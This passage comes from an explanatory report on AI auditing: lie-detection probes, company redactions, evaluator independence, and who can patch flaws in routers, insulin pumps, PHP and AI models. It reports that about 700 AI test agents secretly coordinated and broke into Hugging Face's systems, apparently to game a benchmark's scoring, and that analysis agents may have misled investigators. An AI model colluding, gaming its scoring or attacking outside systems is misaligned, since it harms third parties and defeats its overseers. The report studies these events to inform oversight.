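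| Detecting manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detecting lies | 4 language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

### Fairness gaps and manipulated answers

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

If a lending model gives men an average score of 0.62 and women 0.50, the gap is 0.12. The team trained its 1,650 classifiers on invented data. It rewarded a large gap in some and penalized it in others, so that the probes would be used on classifiers with a wide range of gaps.

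More access reduced the error in the estimated gap by 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because the gap depends only on the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already sees. The auditor's main difficulty is collecting enough outputs to estimate two averages well.

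In the manipulation task, the auditor asks about one case and a dishonest developer returns the model's response to a different one. For example, an auditor might ask how a hiring model scores an older applicant and receive the score of a similar applicant who scored higher. In the experiment, the substitute was the most similar case that got the opposite prediction with about the same confidence, which made the swap hard to notice.

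The researchers scored the probes by how well they separated manipulated responses from honest ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the prediction stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. On average, adding the model's raw score, which shows its confidence, raised the probes' score by 0.08. The last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05. The first hidden layer is closest to the input, so it probably keeps traces of the original case that later layers lose.

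These gains bring the average to only about 0.7, so even full access left many swaps undetected. More queries helped only up to about 100 per model, and a larger probe rarely helped. Auditors who worry that a company is faking its answers have good reason to insist on internal access, since a black-box auditor in this experiment could not make up for the lack of it with more queries.

### Detecting lies in language models

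For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open-weight language models: Mistral (24 billion weights), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). The conversations came from Liars' Bench, a public collection with each reply labeled as honest or a lie. A user asked whether a statement was true, and the model had hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and would otherwise give the right answer.

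Internal access helped most here too, but nearly all of the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. On average, access to that layer raised the score by 0.13, while each further layer added 0.01 or less.

| | 100 conversations | 3,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe with one hidden layer trained on 100 conversations did slightly better than one with no hidden layers trained on 3,000. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

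The averages hide large differences between the models. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and where more data could make up for missing layers. A rule that based auditors' access on tests of Gemma would probably give auditors of Mistral too little access.

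The team then tested the probes on three kinds of lies that were not in their training data. In one set, a model falsely told a user with harmful intentions that it didn't know an answer. In another, it chose a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it contradicted its earlier description of itself. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on the new ones.

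Probes sometimes scored worse when they had more access to a model. On lies in which the model changed its answer under pressure, the score was highest when the probe used only word probabilities and modestly lower when it also used hidden layers. With 3,000 conversations, the score was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing. For probes that used hidden layers, more data tended to lower scores on new lies, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. Larger probes scored slightly higher, by 0.030.

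Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes overfitted, learning details specific to their training examples. The hidden layers of a model told to lie may partly reflect the instruction itself, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor with full access could then mistakenly report that a model is honest, because the detector recognizes only one kind of dishonesty.

### How far the results apply

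The findings on fairness and manipulation come from tiny simulated models. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 weights, whereas the language models in the third task had tens of billions. A commercial hiring model might have hundreds of inputs, and a developer trying to deceive an auditor could use a subtler method than swapping one case for another. The order of importance could plausibly hold for larger systems, but the figures aren't a sound basis for a legal standard.

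The lie-detection models were much more realistic in size, but the lies came from a benchmark that labels every reply. An auditor of a new model has no such labels and has to find or provoke lies first. The team also didn't test access to weights or training data, so its finding that extra layers add little doesn't mean access to weights would add little.

The study also measures compute narrowly, by the size of the probe. This leaves out the compute needed to run thousands of experiments on a large model, which can be a serious obstacle for an outside auditor. Still, regulators can use the study to ask which combination of access, data and compute a particular audit needs, which is a better question than how much access auditors should have in general.

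### The dispute over publication

An audit with excellent access does the public little good if the company can suppress the findings. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought more control than this. The companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, the two people said, because the findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that people working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. The proposed precautions included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working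 at more than one company at a time.

Stan (2026) draws on the same report in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, and writes that both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. This account relies on anonymous sources, and both companies' own accounts differ from it. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided for themselves what methods to use and what to conclude and publish, but that it reviewed and approved newer firms' reports until those firms knew its models better. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve entire reports, that it typically removed only confidential details, and that evaluators were free to tell readers about large cuts.

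Companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who learns how a company trained its best model could save a rival months of work by sharing that knowledge, even without copying any files. Attackers also target evaluators. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys to public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

But information about a company's faults can also be a trade secret. Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Suppose a company rewards a model in training for finishing tasks quickly, and this teaches the model to fake its results. The reward is both a trade secret and the cause of the danger. If the company removes it from the report, readers learn that the model cheats but can't tell whether other companies are making the same mistake.

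Both companies were also seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market flotations, so they had a reason to avoid bad news as well as leaks. Outsiders can't easily tell which motive led to a redaction.

### What evaluators accepted

On 18 September, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their methods, findings and access. It also opposed any payment that depends on what the evaluators find.

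The agreements that followed gave them less. On 16 November, OpenAI signed up METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms that Apollo published. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions.

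Conversations with employees have a stricter rule. If an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if it verifies it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumors and careless remarks, but it also makes an honest employee's warning harder to report.

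Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access on 12 September. The four organizations instead get, in OpenAI's words, "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and each has a set subject. METR can choose its own priorities within one large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work seems to Mowshowitz much like a contract job.

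On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it couldn't make all its safety information public because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this material and publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

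In an earlier case, METR (2025) checked OpenAI's method for testing the dangers of its open-weight model gpt-oss and let OpenAI review the resulting post. METR did not change its conclusions, but removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared a published OpenAI paper with a confidential draft to show how OpenAI had responded to METR's advice on clearer risk thresholds. Readers therefore lost some evidence of whether outside criticism had made a difference, although METR told them what kind of passage it had removed and why.

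### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software flaws, and some had received impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked.

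Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out the investigation. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and published their report on 26 August.

On 29 July they and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were they for internal use, testing or release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
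3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded several matters the public would want to know about, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in reached, and whether the company's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also didn't examine how the behavior arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period covered as 26 June to 13 July, although agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May and compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

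The original plan was for two days, and the team started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In their drafts, the investigators pointed out the gaps in this data, and OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They ended with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files. To check for missing agents, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

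Without the two extra visits, the findings would have depended on a much smaller sample chosen by the company under investigation. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitations, but it could have chosen not to make them.

The team could not question the research prototype that accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the prototype and barred its own researchers from accessing it too. The team also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could request data, and it spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

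The team needed a lot of compute. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read in six days, so AI agents did most of the analysis. The team used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, which also raised its rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. METR took no other payment.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled the investigators. An auditor with its own money and a choice of models could have used a second model to check the first one's analysis.

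### What OpenAI removed from the report

The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other information not already public. The two sides tried to agree on wording to show readers where redactions were. METR stated at the top of the report that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI had removed "no additional information that was important to our conclusions".

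METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, citing its intellectual property, so METR paraphrased other passages and marked them with special brackets. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the prototype. That omission matters more than the missing quotations, because the training might help explain why the agents behaved as they did.

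In a footnote, METR acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions and is franker than most auditors, but the footnote describes a real conflict of interest.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a similar criticism of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's independence standard. Under the standard, an evaluator's fear of losing future access can still influence the current evaluation. Bak-Coleman adds that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The gap on job offers would be fairly easy to fix by requiring evaluators to disclose offers and wait before accepting one. The fear of losing access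 is harder to address because it will last as long as companies can choose their auditors.

### Ways to protect secrets

Companies and auditors have several ways to reduce the conflict between confidentiality and inspection, and they protect against different things.

The most direct protection for weights and data is a secure room, where auditors work on the company's machines and take away only approved notes. This allows deep access without creating another copy that could be stolen. It would suit the lie-detection audits that Goyal and colleagues simulated, since the company could supply the hidden layers on site. But auditors can still remember what they saw, and the company decides when they can use the room. In its first two days at OpenAI, the METR team didn't have enough time even to get a representative set of transcripts.

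Cryptography may offer an alternative for narrow questions that a fixed calculation can answer, such as the size of a fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues for audits that reveal neither the model nor its data. Such audits would be a poor fit for an investigation like the one at OpenAI, where the researchers learned what to look for as they went along.

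Confidentiality procedures deal with what people remember. A ban on working with two companies at once reduces the risk that secrets will pass between them, but qualified evaluators are scarce, and METR is working with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Applying the ban to individuals rather than organizations would be less restrictive, since METR could assign a separate team to each company. Having company employees watch the evaluators is harder to defend. It might prevent some leaks, but it would also show the company what the evaluators suspect and discourage staff from speaking openly.

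Unlike these two measures, a published redaction statement lets readers know what a company has removed from a report, and it takes the company almost no effort. METR (2026) took this approach with Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of its Opus 4.6 model. It read the unredacted version and assessed the redactions on four criteria, starting with their scope. Readers can then learn, without seeing the missing material, whether it would change the conclusion.

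The reader still has to trust the evaluator, who may want to be invited back. The statement would be more credible if someone without that interest, such as a regulator or an arbitrator chosen in advance, settled the disputed redactions. At a minimum, evaluators should be able to say that they disagree with a redaction. Apollo's agreement partly allows this by letting Apollo explain how a redaction affects its findings.

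Access tiers would set out in advance what an auditor gets. According to Goyal and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues (2026) classify access by how much of the model an auditor can see, what information the auditor receives about training data and safety, and how long the evaluation lasts. With standard tiers, the public could tell a week of black-box testing from months of work inside a company, even if companies advertised both as "independent evaluations".

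Tiers also let a company expose only what the audit requires. The results on fairness suggest that an auditor could often measure unequal treatment with black-box access and many queries. An audit for manipulation would need a tier that includes hidden layers. But the difference between Gemma and Mistral is a reason to treat each tier as a minimum and let auditors request more access when they can explain why they need it. A tier should also specify data and compute, since access to a model doesn't automatically include either.

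### Making access a legal duty

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). Anthropic and other companies have pledged to work with outside auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but each company still negotiates its own terms.

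Existing laws cover only part of the problem. New York City began enforcing a law on automated hiring tools in July 2023, and California approved a law on children's safety and companion chatbots in September 2026. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face break-in did not count as one, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. OpenAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to report that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company.

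The European Union has gone further with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to having independent outside evaluators assess models that could pose the most serious risks, unless a model is similar to one already judged safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The code gives evaluators a stronger position than a private promise would, though much depends on how regulators interpret these exceptions.

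In the United States, the proposed FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would introduce audit requirements for frontier AI companies. Members of the House introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. According to Nolan (2026), the bill has bipartisan support and would place oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, argues that AI governance should be in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned", not inside the national security apparatus.

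Trahan was contrasting the bill with the Trump administration's AI security rules, which the administration has kept private. Organizations on the left and right have asked it to publish them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the approach a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than its predecessor. His objection is a useful warning for anyone drafting an audit law, because if the government keeps both its inspection rules and the results secret, companies bear the cost of an audit while outsiders learn little.

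A legal duty would help most with the problem METR described in its footnote. If a company had to admit an auditor after every serious incident, and could not dismiss one for an unwelcome report, auditors would have less reason to soften their reports. The law would also need to protect the right to publish and limit redactions to specific kinds of secrets. Writing detailed technical requirements into the statute would be risky, since there is still little evidence on what auditors need. A regulator could instead set the access, data and compute required for each type of audit, and revise those requirements as larger experiments replace the simulations.

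## Who can fix security flaws in a locked system

Finding a flaw in a product makes people safer only once someone corrects it and the correction reaches the devices or servers they use. A lock can block the correction at several points, and at some of them only the vendor can let it through.

### From discovery to an installed patch

The table follows the faulty password check in the imaginary router from discovery to repair.

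| Step | What can stop it |
|---|---|
| Someone finds the flaw | Encrypted firmware, or a licence that forbids reverse engineering |
| The finder reports it | Fear of a lawsuit, or a vendor that doesn't answer |
| Someone writes a correction | Source code that only the vendor has |
| Someone tests and approves it | A certification rule, or a ban on changes |
| The vendor signs it | A vendor that refuses or no longer exists |
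| The correction reaches owners | A paid maintenance contract, or a dead update server |
| Owners install it | Owners who don't know they need it |

Outsiders can get past some of these obstacles. Researchers often find flaws without the source code, and a skilled programmer can sometimes fix one by altering the finished program. But even a skilled programmer can't get a fix past a properly implemented signature check.

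A contract can stop a correction that is already finished and signed, as with IBM's firmware updates for servers.

Vendors have limited commercial incentive to fix security flaws in old products. A patch costs money to write and test, usually brings in no revenue, and may lead owners to delay buying a new model.

Releasing a patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what the vendor changed. Owners who install the patch late may therefore be in more danger after the release than before it.

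### The US rule on foreign-made routers

Sometimes a regulator prevents a willing vendor from patching. On 23 March 2026, the FCC added consumer routers made in any foreign country to its Covered List of communications equipment that it considers an unacceptable risk to national security. The law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026) explains that these routers could no longer receive new approvals. Existing approvals stayed valid, but manufacturers generally could not change routers they had already certified. A manufacturer could avoid the listing only by getting conditional approval from the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security.

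The ban on changes came from a rule the FCC revised in October 2025, before it listed the routers. Manufacturers can normally make "permissive changes" to an approved device without certifying it again. Class I changes, which do not degrade the characteristics the FCC certified, generally need no filing, while Class II changes require the manufacturer to submit test results. The revision removed both options for equipment on the Covered List. Security patches count as permissive changes, so the listing would have barred patches for routers people already had at home.

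The FCC evidently saw the problem, because it suspended the ban the same day. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) let routers approved before the listing receive updates, including security patches, until at least 1 March 2027. The agency had listed foreign-made drones on 22 December 2025 but took 30 days to grant them a similar waiver.

The waiver was temporary. *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that after 1 March 2027 a router could receive no software or firmware updates unless it had a conditional approval or the FCC extended the waiver.

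On 8 May the FCC extended the exception until at least 1 January 2029. According to Tom's Hardware, the agency reasoned that blocking security patches could create cybersecurity risks. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) also widened the exception to include Class II updates that reduce harm to consumers. FCC staff said they would recommend that the commission consider writing the exception into its rules.

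A government that distrusts a router manufacturer has a security reason to block its updates, since the manufacturer could use one to plant spyware. But blocking updates leaves the router running firmware that the same manufacturer wrote, along with any flaws that criminals know about.

Signed firmware would have made this problem worse, although no vendor's lock caused it. The owner of an unlocked router could have installed OpenWrt and received updates from its developers, but the owner of a locked router had no substitute for the manufacturer's firmware. This included owners of the models that TP-Link locked during the earlier dispute over radio settings. If the waiver had expired, they would have had to keep using a router with known flaws or buy another one.

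Some manufacturers have since obtained conditional approvals. Telecompaper's *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers* reports two. *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that ASUS has one until 6 March 2028, but that TP-Link still had none on 11 September. Owners of older TP-Link routers therefore depend on the waiver for patches, and a router bought in 2025 could easily still be in use in 2029.

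### Insulin pumps without a patch

In June 2019 the medical device maker Medtronic recalled several models of insulin pump from its MiniMed 508 and Paradigm lines because someone nearby could take control of them by radio. The pumps communicate wirelessly with a blood glucose meter and other accessories. An attacker with the right skills and equipment could change a pump's settings to give the patient too much insulin or none, either of which can be dangerous. Medtronic (2019) credits several groups of outside researchers with the work that led to the disclosure.

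According to the trade publication 24x7, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that Medtronic was "unable to adequately update" the insulin pumps with any software. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT522K Insulin Pump* (2020), the official record for one model, therefore covers all software versions. Medtronic was instead to provide alternative pumps to an estimated 4,000 patients in the United States, according to the American Hospital Association (2019).

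A remote control for the Paradigm pumps had a related flaw. Patients could use the remote, which was similar to a car key fob, to give themselves a dose without reaching for the pump. Medtronic (2018) disclosed that someone nearby could copy the remote's radio signals. A patient who learned of this could stop using the remote and operate the pump directly, but could not fix the flaw.

Medtronic updated its bulletin in October 2021, more than three years after the first disclosure. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the company expanded its recall of the remote after deciding that the risks outweighed the benefits of continued use. Medtronic had received no reports of injuries from the flaw.

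The pumps are not a clear case of a harmful commercial lock, because even Medtronic had no adequate software fix, so giving patients a signing key or the source code might not have helped. The case does show how much owners depend on the vendor to replace a device that software cannot fix. Medtronic was still in business, had a regulator watching it, and needed to replace only a few thousand pumps in the United States, whereas a bankrupt router maker with a million customers would not replace any of its routers.

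### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, more than 70% of websites use PHP, an open-source programming language. Anyone can read its code, change it and run the changed version. In October 2026, its developers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a web server without logging in.

The more serious flaw occurred when a request reached its memory limit while PHP was preparing some data. PHP could then leave that data unfinished and later treat it as complete. On one common type of server, an attacker could cause this before the website's own code started running.

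| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer sees the first signs of the memory problem |
| 11 August 2026 | The security firm Calif and OpenAI separately report that it can give attackers control |
| 25 September | PHP developers propose a fix |
| 17 October | Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October | Word of the flaws leaks |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches |
| 19 November | PHP patches seven more critical flaws |

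The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays some of the language's developers, gives its account in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). In 2024 it arranged PHP's first outside security audit in years. While correcting one of the audit's findings, a developer noticed the memory problem, but nobody knew how an attacker could use it. The security team drew up several fixes, each with drawbacks, and tried to choose one by consensus. Work stalled and restarted for months, a delay the foundation calls "a structural failure".

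Outside audits ended the delay. The foundation had scanned PHP with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026. On 30 July, Calif began an audit under an OpenAI program for securing open-source software, and twelve days later Calif reported a working attack. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and later in August the security firm Wiz found more ways to attack. The foundation then made the fix its top priority.

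The patches came 71 days after those reports. That is fairly quick for a fix that touched 390 files (Daubois, 2026, *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*). It looks much slower when counted from 2024. Everyone had permission to correct PHP during those two years, but only a small group of developers knew the relevant code well enough, and they had other work.

AI has probably made this shortage of people more noticeable. Between 1 July and mid-October, the security team published 15 vulnerabilities and reviewed more than 100 other reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI tools help the team check reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

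### How the secret got out

The developers planned to release the patches on 22 October so that companies distributing PHP could prepare updated versions in advance. This required many organizations to keep a secret. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack, which kept circulating after the company deleted it. PHP released the patches a day early. According to the foundation, the software distributor Chainguard had already published versions containing the fix, which any attacker could study while most users were still waiting for it.

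The leak does not explain the earliest attack. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before rumors spread widely. Someone may have leaked the details privately, or someone else may have found the flaw independently. Attack attempts became common soon after the patches came out.

A vendor of closed software has an advantage because it can write, sign and distribute a patch while telling very few outsiders, but outsiders can't check its work. PHP's first fix for PHP2Shell, which was incomplete, was still open to review. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the November release also corrected that fix.

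Owners then had to install the patches. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new version and how to confirm they had it. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) later asked whether the security industry had overreacted. Taking a site offline for a few hours was a reasonable precaution for an operator who could not yet install the patch, because attack attempts were already under way.

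### Versions that PHP no longer supports

The official patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later. Greig cites an analysis that found about 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, or about 15%, showed a version that the project no longer supports. The security company Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of all vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

These owners had lost their vendor's support, but no lock kept them from using someone else's fix. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) lists source-code patches for PHP 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1, versions that are no longer officially supported. The owner of a website on PHP 7.4 could apply the patch or pay a programmer to do so. If a manufacturer had abandoned a router with signed firmware, the owner would have to persuade the manufacturer to sign a fix.

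The Talos estimate is a reason not to expect too much from open code. Many old servers probably belong to people who have forgotten about them, and the right to install a patch doesn't help a server nobody maintains. A vendor that can update its devices automatically may protect neglected ones better, as long as it keeps writing patches.

### Correcting AI models

AI models can also have flaws that need fixing, such as a jailbreak that reliably gets past the safeguards. Who can fix them depends on where the model runs.

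| System | Who can correct it | Who gets the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Router with signed firmware | The vendor | Owners who receive the update |
| PHP | Anyone with the skill | Owners who install the patch |
| AI model on the developer's servers | The developer | Every customer at once |
| Downloaded AI model | Anyone with the skill and computing power | People who choose the corrected copy |

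A developer that hosts its own model can fix it faster than any other vendor discussed here, as OpenAI showed when it reversed its GPT-4o update. But a customer who finds a fault can only put a filter in front of the model, stop using it or wait for the developer to fix it. Customers also can't refuse a change. A hospital that has tested a model on its own cases may find that a correction made for other users has made the model worse for the hospital's purpose.

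A university could download a model, fine-tune away a fault and publish the result the same week, even if the original developer had lost interest or gone out of business. The faulty copies would remain, however, since nobody can recall them. Forgotten PHP servers pose a similar problem, but nearly everyone who runs PHP would want the patch if they knew about it, while someone who chose a model for its weak safeguards would not want the fix.

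Some arrangements fall in between. A hosting company that runs an open-weight model can correct it for all its customers without the original developer's help. An encrypted model on a phone or in a car is much more like the router, because only the vendor can change it and the change has to reach every device.

A fix to a model is also harder to check than a fix to ordinary software. PHP's developers could point to the lines that caused the memory problem and let others read the replacement. Fine-tuning changes many weights. Nobody can confirm by reading them that the fault is gone, so the developer has to test the model again, including for faults that the fix may have introduced. Outsiders can repeat those tests more thoroughly if they have the weights.

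### Support periods and the Cyber Resilience Act

A law can require vendors to keep writing patches. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) does this for most products that contain software or connect to a network. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and the law will apply in full from 11 December 2027.

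The reporting duty covers flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Skadden's law firm guide *Get Ready* (2026) points out that it does not strictly require the manufacturer to correct them. The duty to provide security updates starts when the full law takes effect in December 2027. Until then, the Act relies on the pressure a manufacturer will feel to fix a flaw it has reported to regulators. National security teams can also warn users if the manufacturer fails to do so in time.

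From December 2027, manufacturers must set a support period that matches how long they expect people to use the product. This period must generally be at least five years. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, quotes the Commission's guidance that "five years is a floor, not a default" and that longer-lasting products should have longer support. Security updates must also stay available for at least ten years. If a manufacturer sells a router in January 2028 with five years of support, it can stop writing patches in January 2033, but owners must still be able to download existing patches in 2037.

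Most devices now in use will not benefit from the Act. According to Addleshaw Goddard, it generally covers products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting requirement, however, applies to older products too and continues after support ends, although manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws.

The owner of a router bought in 2024 may therefore learn that criminals are exploiting it, even though the Act doesn't require anyone to patch it. The warning is still useful because the attackers already know about the flaw and the owner can unplug the router.

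European and American rules could eventually conflict. Suppose the FCC approved a router model before March 2026, and its Taiwanese manufacturer still sells it in Europe in 2028. The Act would require security updates for the European units. If the FCC let its waiver expire in January 2029 and the model had no conditional approval, the manufacturer could not send the same updates to American units.

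A manufacturer that goes bankrupt during the support period also can't keep writing patches, even if the law requires them. Even if the company survives, some of its devices often still work when the support period ends.

### Releasing keys when support ends

Requiring vendors to release their signing keys when support ends is one way to help owners of abandoned devices. Anyone could then sign a fix that the devices would accept. Volunteers would still have to learn how the hardware works and write the firmware, but without the key, even skilled volunteers couldn't get the devices to accept it.

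The security objection to releasing the signing key is that criminals would get it too. They could sign malicious firmware, and every device of that model would treat it as genuine. Security engineers recommend storing the matching public key in read-only memory, and owners of devices built that way couldn't protect themselves by replacing it. If the manufacturer had used the same signing key for newer models, releasing it would endanger those as well.

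Suppose a vendor abandons 100,000 routers with a known flaw and publishes its firmware signing key (the figures are invented). Volunteers write good replacement firmware, and the 5,000 owners who install it are safer. The other 95,000 routers still have the flaw and now also accept malicious firmware from anyone who can reach their update function.

How much publishing the signing key harms these owners depends on the flaw. If attackers can already take complete control of the router, the key lets them do little more, though malware signed with it may be harder to remove. If the flaw is minor, publishing the key could do much more harm than the flaw.

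The vendor could avoid most of this danger by releasing an unlocking method instead of the key. Its last official update could let owners turn off the signature check or add a key they choose, but only by pressing a button on the device, which a remote attacker can't do. In the example, the same 5,000 owners could install the replacement firmware, and the other 95,000 routers would keep rejecting unsigned software.

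Requiring physical access to unlock a device gives weaker protection if the device is in a public place, or if it is second-hand and a previous owner could have altered it. The vendor could reduce this risk by having the device erase its data when someone unlocks it and show a warning each time it starts after that. A router maker could also leave the separate lock on the radio settings in place.

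Another option is to give the key to a trusted organization, which would sign only fixes it had checked. This would help owners who would never unlock a device themselves, because they could keep receiving ordinary updates. It would suit a medical device better than publishing the key would, since a patient can't judge whether replacement firmware is safe. But the organization would need money and experts for as long as people used the products. Nvidia's objection to a single point of failure would also apply, because a collection of keys from many vendors would be a very attractive target.

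Vendors have little commercial reason to choose any of these options, because a customer whose router lasts another five years doesn't need to buy a new one. A legal duty would have to apply before the product goes on sale, because a company that has closed cannot sign a final update, and its key may be lost. The manufacturer could build in an unlocking method that becomes available after the support period, or deposit the key with a third party.

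## How liability rules affect the decision to lock

A manufacturer that lets owners unlock an old router may worry about being blamed for what they install. If the new firmware overheats the router and starts a fire, the victim will probably sue the manufacturer, which has more money than the volunteer who wrote the firmware. Even if the manufacturer wins, it has to pay lawyers and experts to show that its own work was not at fault. A lock that keeps out other people's firmware avoids the dispute, and the saving is part of *L* in the vendor's decision rule.

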